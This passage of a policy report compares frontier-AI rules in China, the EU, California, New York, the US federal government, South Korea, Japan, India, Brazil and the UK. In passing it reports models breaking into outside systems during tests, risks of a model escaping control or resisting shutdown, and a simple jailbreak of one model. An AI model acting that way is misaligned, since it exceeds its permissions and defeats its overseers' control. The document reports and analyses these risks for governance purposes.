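Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into standards faster than the United States would. They have some evidence. Four months after the framework's first version appeared in September 2024, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. The standards on labelling AI content took effect within another nine months. Ten days after version 2.0 appeared, the committee invited organisations to help draft a standard on grading risks.

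The European Commission's list of systemic risks also includes weapons and loss of control, so officials in the EU and China have named some of the same dangers. A developer in the EU can be fined for failing to assess them, whereas China's framework carries no penalty.

China's binding law has moved a little in this direction. The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, has an article on AI. According to People's Daily Online, the article supports basic research and provides for better ethics rules, closer risk monitoring and stronger safety oversight. These aims are broad, and developers would still need more detailed rules to know which dangerous capabilities to test for.

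In an August 2025 draft, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and other departments proposed that experts review the ethics of certain AI research, including work on highly autonomous decision-making systems, Mondaq reports. Such a review could cover projects still in the laboratory, where the Interim Measures do not apply.

### Plans for a general AI law

China had no single national AI law as of November 2026, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). On 3 November, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, promised to speed up work on a "foundational" and comprehensive law, along with legislation on data, computing power and algorithms.

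The government had made similar promises earlier in the year. In March, the national legislature said in its annual report that it planned further research on AI legislation, according to Cao and Jiang's *Emerging sectors in legislative focus* (2026). The State Council, China's cabinet, said in its May plan that it would accelerate comprehensive legislation. But none of the 14 draft laws it planned to submit to the legislature was about AI, according to the list in National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). A general law therefore does not seem close, and the interim Measures have been in force for more than three years.

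### Control before release and its costs

Supporters of the Chinese approach value its speed and its narrow rules. The authorities wrote separate measures for recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative services as each became important, without waiting for a general law. Yan Jun, a judge at the Beijing Internet Court, told People's Daily Online that trying to write perfect rules early in a technology's development is unrealistic and could stifle the technology. Zhang Yi, a member of China's top political advisory body, praised the rules for leaving room for trial and error while controlling risks.

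The register gives some support to the favourable comments in the state newspaper, though one would expect such comments there. Filing has not prevented a large market from developing. ABC Color reports that China had more than 700 million users of generative AI by the end of June 2026. The filing requirement also seems to be more than a formality, since a regulator that can keep a service off the market has more power over its provider than one that must investigate after release.

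That control also brings political censorship. Sheehan and Singer identify control of politically sensitive content as the main driver of China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and employment in a supporting role. Consistent with this, the testing standard lists violations of "socialist core values" first among its risks and requires at least 50 questions for each type of risk in that group. A companion standard applies similar controls to training data. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training* notes that the draft of this standard treats censoring criticism of Communist Party rule as part of safety. Some tests in the same procedure protect people from discrimination, defamation and bad medical advice, so a company cannot carry out the useful part without the censorship.

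Officials also have wide discretion. They can decide which services count as able to influence public opinion, and four of the 31 risk types are open-ended categories for "other" violations. A company unsure of the limits has a reason to make its model more cautious than the written rules require, although the cap on refusals partly restrains this.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the tests work, because the CAC's November notice gives the number of services that completed the procedure but not the number refused or any test results. CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter measures, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they update their models.

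There is even less evidence on severe risks. Sheehan and Singer judged in October 2025 that China's system for evaluating them lagged behind that of the United States. A foreign government can learn from a filing number that a service completed a Chinese procedure centred on content, but not whether anyone tested the underlying model for its ability to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

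## State disclosure laws and voluntary federal pledges in the United States

California and New York have passed laws requiring developers of the most advanced models to disclose how they manage severe risks. The United States has no federal supervisor for model developers like the EU's AI Office, and no filing procedure like China's. The federal government has relied mostly on voluntary pledges while trying to override state AI laws, but in June 2026 it used its export-control powers to bar foreigners from two models.

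### Which developers California covers

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes it as the first enforceable framework in the United States for the most advanced models. The law requires disclosure first, to build the evidence for later regulation.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines two groups of developers. A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Most of the law's duties apply only to large frontier developers.

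SB 53 deals with "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- it carries out a cyberattack, or what would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
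- it escapes the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 would therefore not help the woman in Germany whose face appeared in the Kenyan agency's advertisement, no matter how advanced the image model was.

### The safety framework and the release report

A large frontier developer must first write and publish a "frontier AI framework". In it, the company explains how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, and how it uses outside evaluators. The framework must also cover how the company protects unreleased weights from theft and the risks of using a model internally, including the risk that the model gets around human oversight.

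The law requires the company to follow its own framework, review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days with a justification. It doesn't set the thresholds or prescribe any test. Requiring companies to follow their own frameworks makes their voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives cautious companies a reason to promise little.

Frontier developers must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. The report must state the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. Companies can include all this in the "system cards" that many already publish with their models.

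Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. The state keeps these summaries confidential, along with reports of serious incidents. Companies may redact their public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what they removed and why.

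Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts these public reports with the EU's system, in which developers disclose similar information directly to regulators. A regulator in Brazil or Kenya can read a report published in California without any agreement with the state. But SB 53 does not give California any of the AI Office's powers to check a developer's claims, and it does not let the state block a release.

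### Whistleblowers and penalties

California has no inspectors, so it depends heavily on people inside the companies to report problems. SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from silencing or punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to deal with the problem. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

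Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the employee who made the report. The main weakness is that these protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who discovers a problem while doing other work would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

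Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which apply to large frontier developers and go up to $1 million per violation. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine for one violation would be 0.002% of that revenue, while the EU's maximum is 3%. Several violations could cost more, and a public lawsuit might do more damage than the fine.

Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust the law's definitions by regulation. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the definitions every year from January 2027, but these take effect only if the legislature enacts them.

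### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the amended act closely follows SB 53 in many respects.

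New York's RAISE Act now uses California's definition of covered models. The original version covered only models that met two thresholds, 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). As in California, large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it.

New York gives its officials more room to develop the rules than California does. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can issue regulations, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and developers must file disclosures with the state. MultiState adds that large developers will pay assessments to fund this oversight. The office could therefore clarify or add to developers' duties without waiting for the legislature, and no California agency has equivalent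 authority.

New York's law is weaker in other respects. It has no whistleblower protections, and legislators dropped a requirement for outside audits. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that they also lowered the fines, which in the original bill could reach $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. The Act exempts academic research and applies only to frontier models developed or operated in New York.

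### One model under four laws

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a chatbot model using 5×10^25 operations. That is five times the EU's threshold for systemic risk and half of California's threshold for a frontier model. The table shows what happens if the company releases the model.

| Jurisdiction | What triggers the duties | Result for this model |
|---|---|---|
| EU | More than 10^25 operations, if the model is on the EU market | The Act presumes systemic risk, unless the developer shows otherwise |
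| California | More than 10^26 operations | Not a frontier model, so no duties under SB 53 |
| New York, from January 2027 | More than 10^26 operations | Not a frontier model, so no duties under the RAISE Act |
| China | A public service in mainland China that could influence public opinion | A filing only if the company offers such a service there, regardless of compute |

The company would have to meet the EU's extra duties for such models, but it could release the same model in California without publishing a safety framework or a risk assessment.

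The model's status under California's SB 53 could change after release, because the law counts later training as well as the original run. If the company used another 6×10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, the total would reach 1.1×10^26 and the new version would be a frontier model.

### Are compute thresholds still useful?

Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and many with far fewer, according to its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026). These figures, which the company disclosed in December, are strong evidence against a threshold of 10^26. Kaplan's fellow co-founder Sam McCandlish said in IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* that some of the models below that threshold advanced the frontier. He attributed many recent gains to better algorithms and warned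 that the threshold could miss highly capable models. He said that relying on it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside regulation.

An earlier sign of this was the research group Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI used less compute to pre-train GPT-5 than it had used for the model's predecessor, as reported in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone*. A law aimed at the most advanced models can therefore miss some of them, even when their developer is large and well known.

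Replacing compute is difficult, though. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text before post-training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the proposal but noted that this measure omits everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a loss of 0.876 and its o3 model has a loss of 0.902, where lower is better. Yet IT之家 reports that GPT-4.5 scores 137 and o3 scores 149 on a capability index that Anthropic uses, so a limit on loss would have restricted the weaker model first. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the AI commentator Zvi notes that loss is also hard to compare between companies because they use different data and divide text into units differently.

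SB 53 lists three qualities California should look for when it revises its definitions. Developers should be able to tell before training whether the law will cover them, the calculation should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify it. Compute does well on the first two, but a capability test fails the first.

Compute is hard for outsiders to verify because developers usually keep their figures secret. McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's. A regulator that can demand records could still check the figures more easily than it could settle an argument about how dangerous a model is.

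The best argument for keeping a threshold is therefore that it works as a first filter. It determines which developers must test their models, and the tests then measure how dangerous those models are. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25, and McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. The lower threshold would bring the 5×10^25 model under SB 53, while the revenue condition would still exempt small companies from the heaviest duties.

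The lower threshold would also become outdated. If the compute needed to train an equally capable model halved each year, a threshold ten times lower would offset little more than three years of progress. California officials, unlike the European Commission, cannot designate individual models below the threshold.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

After President Trump revoked the Biden administration's order on AI in January 2025, federal policy shifted towards stopping states from regulating AI. Under the doctrine of preemption, a valid federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it or that Congress has expressly excluded.

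Congress has so far refused to preempt state AI laws. In summer 2025, Senator Ted Cruz proposed barring states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). An attempt to add preemption to the annual defence bill also failed. By March 2026, the White House and its allies in Congress were trying a third time, with a package of bills on children's online safety, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*.

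The president signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones. States with such laws would lose access to some federal broadband money. The Justice Department created its task force in January 2026, but the Commerce Department's review was among several steps that had stalled by the spring, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026). In March, the White House published a four-page legislative framework with no legal force.

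In July, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, sought comments on a proposed policy statement. The statement would treat a state law such as Colorado's AI Act as preempted wherever it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no such authority.

As of 29 November 2026, none of these attempts had produced a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An executive order can direct federal agencies but cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 still applies and the RAISE Act is still due to take effect in January. Federal pressure may change state law even without a court ruling. After Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, the state replaced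 it in May 2026 with a law based mainly on notices, before any court had decided the cases.

### The June order against two Anthropic models

In spring 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears that AI would speed up attacks on software. The administration considered requiring companies to get government clearance before releasing certain models, and one of its economic advisers compared the idea to the approval of new medicines. By early June, an executive order had directed the National Security Agency to develop classified benchmarks for models' hacking abilities.

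The Commerce Department then went much further in one case, sending Anthropic a letter on 12 June that ordered it to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic published the demand that evening (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026), and a US official confirmed to Bloomberg Law that the department had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied.

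The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company argued that other public models could do the same, and that recalling every model with such a narrow weakness would stop nearly all new releases.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. According to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models. Lutnick said publicly that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable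 5, Mythos 5* reports.

National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. The federal government can therefore withdraw a model faster than the EU normally could, but it did so without published criteria. Anthropic, which had that same week called for a power to block dangerous models, objected that the order lacked a transparent process set out in law. Foreign businesses had even less protection. The Brazilian start-up in the earlier example would have lost its model overnight if it had built its editor on Fable 5.

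Rules for later releases remained unclear. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that White House officials met the leading developers in early August to end the confusion, but the government annoyed smaller companies by not publishing the resulting rules.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI. Several of the companies had recently disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests.

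Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out four layers of control that each company should have:

- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and prevent it from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
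- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses them;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. But the accord does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, and it sets no penalty for a breach (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026). President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

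Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the commitments a significant positive step, but AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* argues that every signatory already had such controls and that the commitments required less than the companies had publicly demanded that month. Still, the promise of outside audits goes beyond SB 53 on paper. A company could make that promise enforceable in California by including it in its published framework, which SB 53 requires it to follow.

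The FTC has more power over these companies than the accord does. On 30 September, it said it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others over how they contained their AI agents and disclosed incidents. AI Central reports that the agency planned to demand documents and testimony.

### The October task force

On 4 October, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the chairman of the FTC and the Pentagon's chief technology officer among the force's members. The group coordinates federal AI policy and reports to the president and his chief of staff.

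The task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so its report would be due in early February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. Its charter, as summarised in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, leaves industry mainly responsible for managing risk. The task force will review how the government learns of hacks and other incidents, and recommend improvements that agencies can make under their existing powers. It therefore seems unlikely to propose a new regulator.

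### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. From January they will run the committees, which will let them summon executives, demand documents and decide which AI bills advance. Democrats also gained control of more states, including 30 governorships. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) think the states may move faster than Congress.

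The elections did not change any existing AI law. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so Democrats will need some Republican support. President Trump can still veto what Congress passes, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. His executive orders also remain in force.

The leading bill has already begun to change. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI. In exchange, large developers would have faced independent audits every six months and penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

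Their later FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan is now rewriting it so that stricter state laws survive. Lau and colleagues report that the new version would also require disclosures and audits when developers use AI to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

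### One federal rule or many state laws?

Supporters of a single federal rule argue that a patchwork of state laws is expensive to follow and favours large companies. In 2025, 38 states passed about 100 AI measures, according to Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025). A company like Anthropic can pay lawyers to keep track of them, but a start-up may have to stay out of some states. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology industry association, says state laws can also conflict, since some require services to check users' ages while others restrict the collection of the information needed to do so (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

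Opponents reply that a federal rule cannot replace state laws if Congress never writes one. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, told the same panel that states had acted because Congress had not, and that they can test different approaches for Congress. He objected even to a three-year freeze because AI changes so quickly. Butler (2025), EPIC's director, adds in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* that there is no evidence that AI companies cannot comply with existing state laws.

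The argument that state laws form a patchwork is more convincing for rules on uses, such as age checks, than for rules on frontier models. New York rewrote its law to match California's definitions, and both states place their main duties on a few large developers. A start-up that builds an app on someone else's model has no duties under California's SB 53. Yet the three areas in the FRONTIER Act concern model developers, for whom the state laws conflict least.

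There is still a good case for federal action on frontier models. A dangerous model can cause harm in every state, and a federal agency could have expertise and classified information for testing it that California lacks. Fiefia accepts a federal role in catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but wants states to keep their power over fraud, deepfakes and children's safety.

A federal law could also set a minimum and let states go further, as Trahan's "floor preemption" would by overriding only weaker state laws. Butler wants Congress to match the strongest state protections, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposes broad preemption, according to Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. With a federal minimum, companies would still face different rules in different states, and somebody would have to decide which ones were stricter. That could be difficult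 with the two existing laws, since New York has a rule-making office that California lacks, while California protects whistleblowers and New York does not.

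## How countries without a leading developer govern models built abroad

Most countries have no frontier developer. Their governments cannot inspect the laboratory or revoke the company's licence, and the developer has largely settled what a model can do by the time it reaches their citizens. Schwab and colleagues call such states "AI middle powers" if their markets, regional influence or regulation give them some say in how companies deploy models. By their definition, a state has no frontier developer if no company headquartered there has trained a model using at least 10^26 operations, California's threshold. France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere both fall below that threshold on estimated compute.

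### What these states can control

The most direct way for a government to govern models built abroad is to set conditions that developers must meet before offering them in the country, as the EU does. Large markets have an advantage because a developer that finds the conditions too expensive can more easily abandon a small one. A government can also require foreign companies to appoint a local representative who can answer officials' questions and supply documents.

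Governments are also large customers. Japan's June 2026 guideline on buying generative AI requires suppliers to complete check sheets on testing, and officials must verify a system before release and again after a major model update. These requirements bind only companies that sell to the government. The Australian state of New South Wales requires its agencies to use an assessment framework whose criteria include whether a system resists being shut down.

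Regulators can place duties on the businesses and online platforms they already supervise. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates tells banks to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. A bank that ignores this guidance risks its licence, even though the guidance is not a statute. However, the central bank cannot use that penalty against companies it does not license, and older reporting duties may not cover new kinds of failure. For example, a duty to report data breaches will not apply if a model gives dangerous advice without leaking personal data.

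Finally, a government can test models itself. Anyone can test a public chatbot after release, but a government without the legal power to compel access needs the developer's agreement to examine a closed model before release or in more depth.

### Twenty jurisdictions, four kinds of rule

Schwab and colleagues examined how 20 jurisdictions use these levers. Their sample is Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, the EU, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. They looked for four kinds of provision:

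- duties to assess large-scale risks from general-purpose AI;
- ways to evaluate models or verify claims about them;
- prohibitions, and arrangements for detecting breaches;
- duties to report serious incidents.

Five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and government guidance between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They first decided whether each document concerned general-purpose AI or its particular risks. They usually made one record for each relevant section, noting who had the duty and whether the duty was binding. If a completed search found nothing in one of the four areas, they recorded a "confirmed absence". Outside experts checked the results for every jurisdiction.

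The study found 382 provisions in 101 documents and confirmed that a provision was absent in 205 other cases. Of the 382 provisions, 85 (22%) were in binding law, and 44 of those came from the EU and Brazil. About half the jurisdictions had no binding provision of their own.

Coverage looks much broader if one counts provisions regardless of their legal force. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions in at least three areas, although the figure in the study's conclusion is fifteen. Eleven covered all four areas, including France and Germany, which depend on EU law for some of their coverage. But only five (the EU, the United Kingdom, Australia, Japan and Brazil) had more than one provision in every area. South Africa had no provisions, having withdrawn its draft AI policy in April 2026.

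The difference between activity and obligation is clearest in evaluation. Of the 136 provisions found on evaluation and verification, six were binding, and 90 allowed or required organisations to assess themselves. Eleven jurisdictions had a public body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office could act on its findings.

Legal requirements for developers to evaluate their models seem to be very rare outside the EU. The study's headline finding is that no jurisdiction outside the EU has one, but its detailed results list Article 30 of South Korea's AI law as a binding evaluation provision that applies to developers.

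The study is a working paper, and its counts describe legal texts, not what companies do. One long section of a law may count once while several short ones count separately, so the totals are a poor measure of how strong a country's rules are. Its categories come partly from the EU's AI Act, so any comparison favours the EU. The study also leaves out defence, national security and laws that affect AI without addressing its general-purpose risks. A country with few recorded provisions may therefore still have useful privacy or consumer law.

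The table uses the study's figures for five of the countries.

| Country | Main approach | Binding provisions | Who has the binding duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | A general AI law | 8 | AI companies, including some model developers |
| Japan | A promotion law, guidance and government purchasing | 0 | Nobody |
| India | National guidelines and guidance for particular sectors | 1 | Online intermediaries |
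| Brazil | A general bill, with separate rules for courts and elections | 18 | Mainly courts and people who distribute or misuse synthetic media |
| United Kingdom | Government testing and laws for particular sectors | 12 | Mainly online services and people who commit offences |

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea has gone further than the other four countries in regulating developers directly. Its AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea, so a company cannot avoid it by keeping its offices and servers elsewhere.

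The Act has three main sets of duties. Companies that provide generative AI must tell users in advance that they are using AI and must label certain outputs. According to *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide from the US International Trade Administration, an on-screen notice may be enough inside a chatbot or game, but realistic images that users can download need clearer labels.

A second set of rules covers "high-impact" AI, which can seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in areas such as healthcare, lending and recruitment. Providers must manage risks, protect users and arrange human oversight. They decide for themselves whether a system is high-impact, but can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm it.

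The third set covers the most advanced models, whose operators must identify, assess and reduce risks. A model qualifies only if it took more than 10^26 operations to train, uses state-of-the-art technology and could have a broad effect on basic rights. These duties, like California's, would therefore not apply to the earlier example of a model trained with 5×10^25 operations. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that one system can fall under the rules for both advanced and high-impact AI.

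A foreign company without a Korean office must appoint a local representative if it meets any one of four conditions:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year;
- revenue of at least 10 billion won from AI services in that year;
- an average of at least one million Korean users a day over the last three months of that year;
- a previous fine for disobeying an order to suspend a service or correct a breach.

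In September 2025, while the government was preparing these rules, The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* named both companies as likely to be covered. The lawyer Lee Soo-kyung describes the representative's three tasks in 이 (2026), *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?*. The representative submits the results of safety measures for the most advanced models, asks the ministry whether a system is high-impact, and helps the company meet the duties for high-impact systems, including by checking that documents are accurate and current. If the representative breaks the law while doing this work, the law treats the violation as the company's.

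South Korea's fines are small. A company that fails to appoint a representative is fined 20 million won, whether it is the first breach or the third. The maximum fine for any breach is 30 million won, or about $21,000 (Cooley, 2026). That is 0.003% of revenue for a company with revenue of 1 trillion won. The ministry can also take the stronger step of ordering a company to suspend a service that threatens safety.

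Companies have had little reason to fear even these fines so far, because the ministry is generally postponing investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as deaths or human-rights violations. IAPP quotes official documents saying the ministry wanted an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". The first real test of enforcement may therefore come in 2027.

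The law's scope is also unclear in places. Kang Ji-won, a lawyer, told a seminar in November that a lender using its own AI to judge loan applications might claim that it provides loans, not AI, and so has no duty to tell applicants about the system. Applicants would then have difficulty challenging a decision they did not know AI had influenced. Kang wanted the law to rule out this reading, without saying it was correct. At the same seminar, Jeong Jun-hwa of the National Assembly Research Service said the Act did too little to divide responsibility between developers and operators or to help victims obtain compensation (김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*).

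서울신문's *생명·안전 침해 땐 'AI 책임' 부과… "한국, 속도 늦출 여유 없다"* (2026) reported in September that companies had requested only about ten rulings on whether a system was high-impact. The ministry was revising its guidelines and aimed to finish by January 2027.

Korean politicians disagree about what else to change in the AI Basic Act. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) reports that they introduced nine bills to amend it between 22 June and 3 August 2026. One bill would let the government designate and manage models that pose serious risks to national security or public safety. Another would exempt simple photo edits from labelling.

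On 6 November, South Korea's national AI strategy committee told ministries to amend existing laws before proposing new ones, and to clarify companies' duties before adding to them. It made exceptions for defence, which the Act does not cover, and for urgent dangers that existing law cannot address (김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). South Korea therefore seems more likely to refine its law than to build a supervisor like the EU's AI Office.

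### Guidance in Japan and India

Japan passed its AI Promotion Act in May 2025 to promote AI research and use. The Act includes a request that businesses cooperate with government policy, but it sets no penalties. Schwab and colleagues found 25 relevant Japanese provisions, all in guidance or strategy documents.

This may understate the pressure on companies. A Japanese expert told the researchers that businesses understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". The expert's example was telecommunications suppliers, which the government screened on national-security grounds through guidance that never named its target. Companies that want public contracts also have a commercial reason to comply. But this is one anonymous expert's account, and Japanese suppliers may respond to ministries differently from an American developer that sells mostly to consumers.

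India also relies mainly on guidance. Its AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 recommend human approval before an AI system takes critical actions by itself. They also call for tests of whether people can control a system. A committee of the Reserve Bank of India has proposed adversarial testing and independent audits in finance, but these are not yet rules.

The only binding Indian provision in the study comes from the February 2026 rules on synthetic media, which apply to online intermediaries. An Indian bank or hospital can use the government's guidelines to decide what to demand from a foreign supplier. But if the supplier refuses, the guidelines give the bank or hospital no legal right to the model's test results.

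### Brazil's unfinished law

Brazil has drafted some of the strictest duties in the sample. Bill 2338 of 2023 would require developers to assess certain AI systems and report serious incidents. It was still in committee on 30 July 2026, more than three years after it was introduced in the Senate. Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have also drafted general laws with mandatory duties for developers, but none had passed by that date.

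In the meantime, Brazil has adopted binding rules for courts and elections. The National Council of Justice, which oversees the courts, requires audits of the impact assessments that courts carry out on their AI systems. Its 2025 resolution covers all four areas in the study. A 2026 resolution of the electoral court applies to people who distribute synthetic campaign material.

The image-editing start-up in the earlier example has few duties under these rules. If a customer used its tool to make a fake video of a candidate, the electoral resolution could apply to whoever distributed the video but would not apply to the American developer of the underlying model.

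These rules explain why Brazil has less control over developers than South Korea, despite having more than twice as many binding provisions. Brazil's advantage is that its courts and electoral authorities can enforce rules within their own fields without waiting for Congress.

### Testing without a general law in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has strong testing capacity but no general AI statute. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities and weaknesses in their safeguards. Developers choose which models to submit. The institute has no statutory powers, so if it found a serious danger, it could warn the developer and the government but could not order a change or stop a release.

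British law can apply to harmful uses of generative AI. All 12 binding provisions in the study come from the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and none imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models. Other regulators monitor the industry. The competition authority, for example, has committed to tracking partnerships between companies that build and use these models.

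The voluntary arrangement has given the institute experience that few regulators have. Developers may cooperate more readily with testers who cannot fine them. But access depends on developers' goodwill, and a developer with a worrying model has the strongest reason to refuse access.

The United Kingdom might have had more influence over a leading developer if DeepMind had remained British-owned. Google bought the London company in 2014 for more than $500 million. Chatham House now considers the sale a major strategic loss.

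### Should these states try to constrain developers?

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that middle powers should stop trying to influence how American and Chinese companies develop AI because they lack the power to succeed. If an EU rule became a serious burden, a developer could ask the US government to press the EU to relax it. Leicht also doubts that the EU's Code of Practice brings much more transparency than California's SB 53.

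Leicht believes that foreign regulation of technology works best when mid-level officials can agree on it before politicians and the public pay much attention. Companies then adapt to the rules, which makes the rules harder to undo. AI is now too prominent for this, and Leicht expects any US administration to resist foreign control of the country's AI industry.

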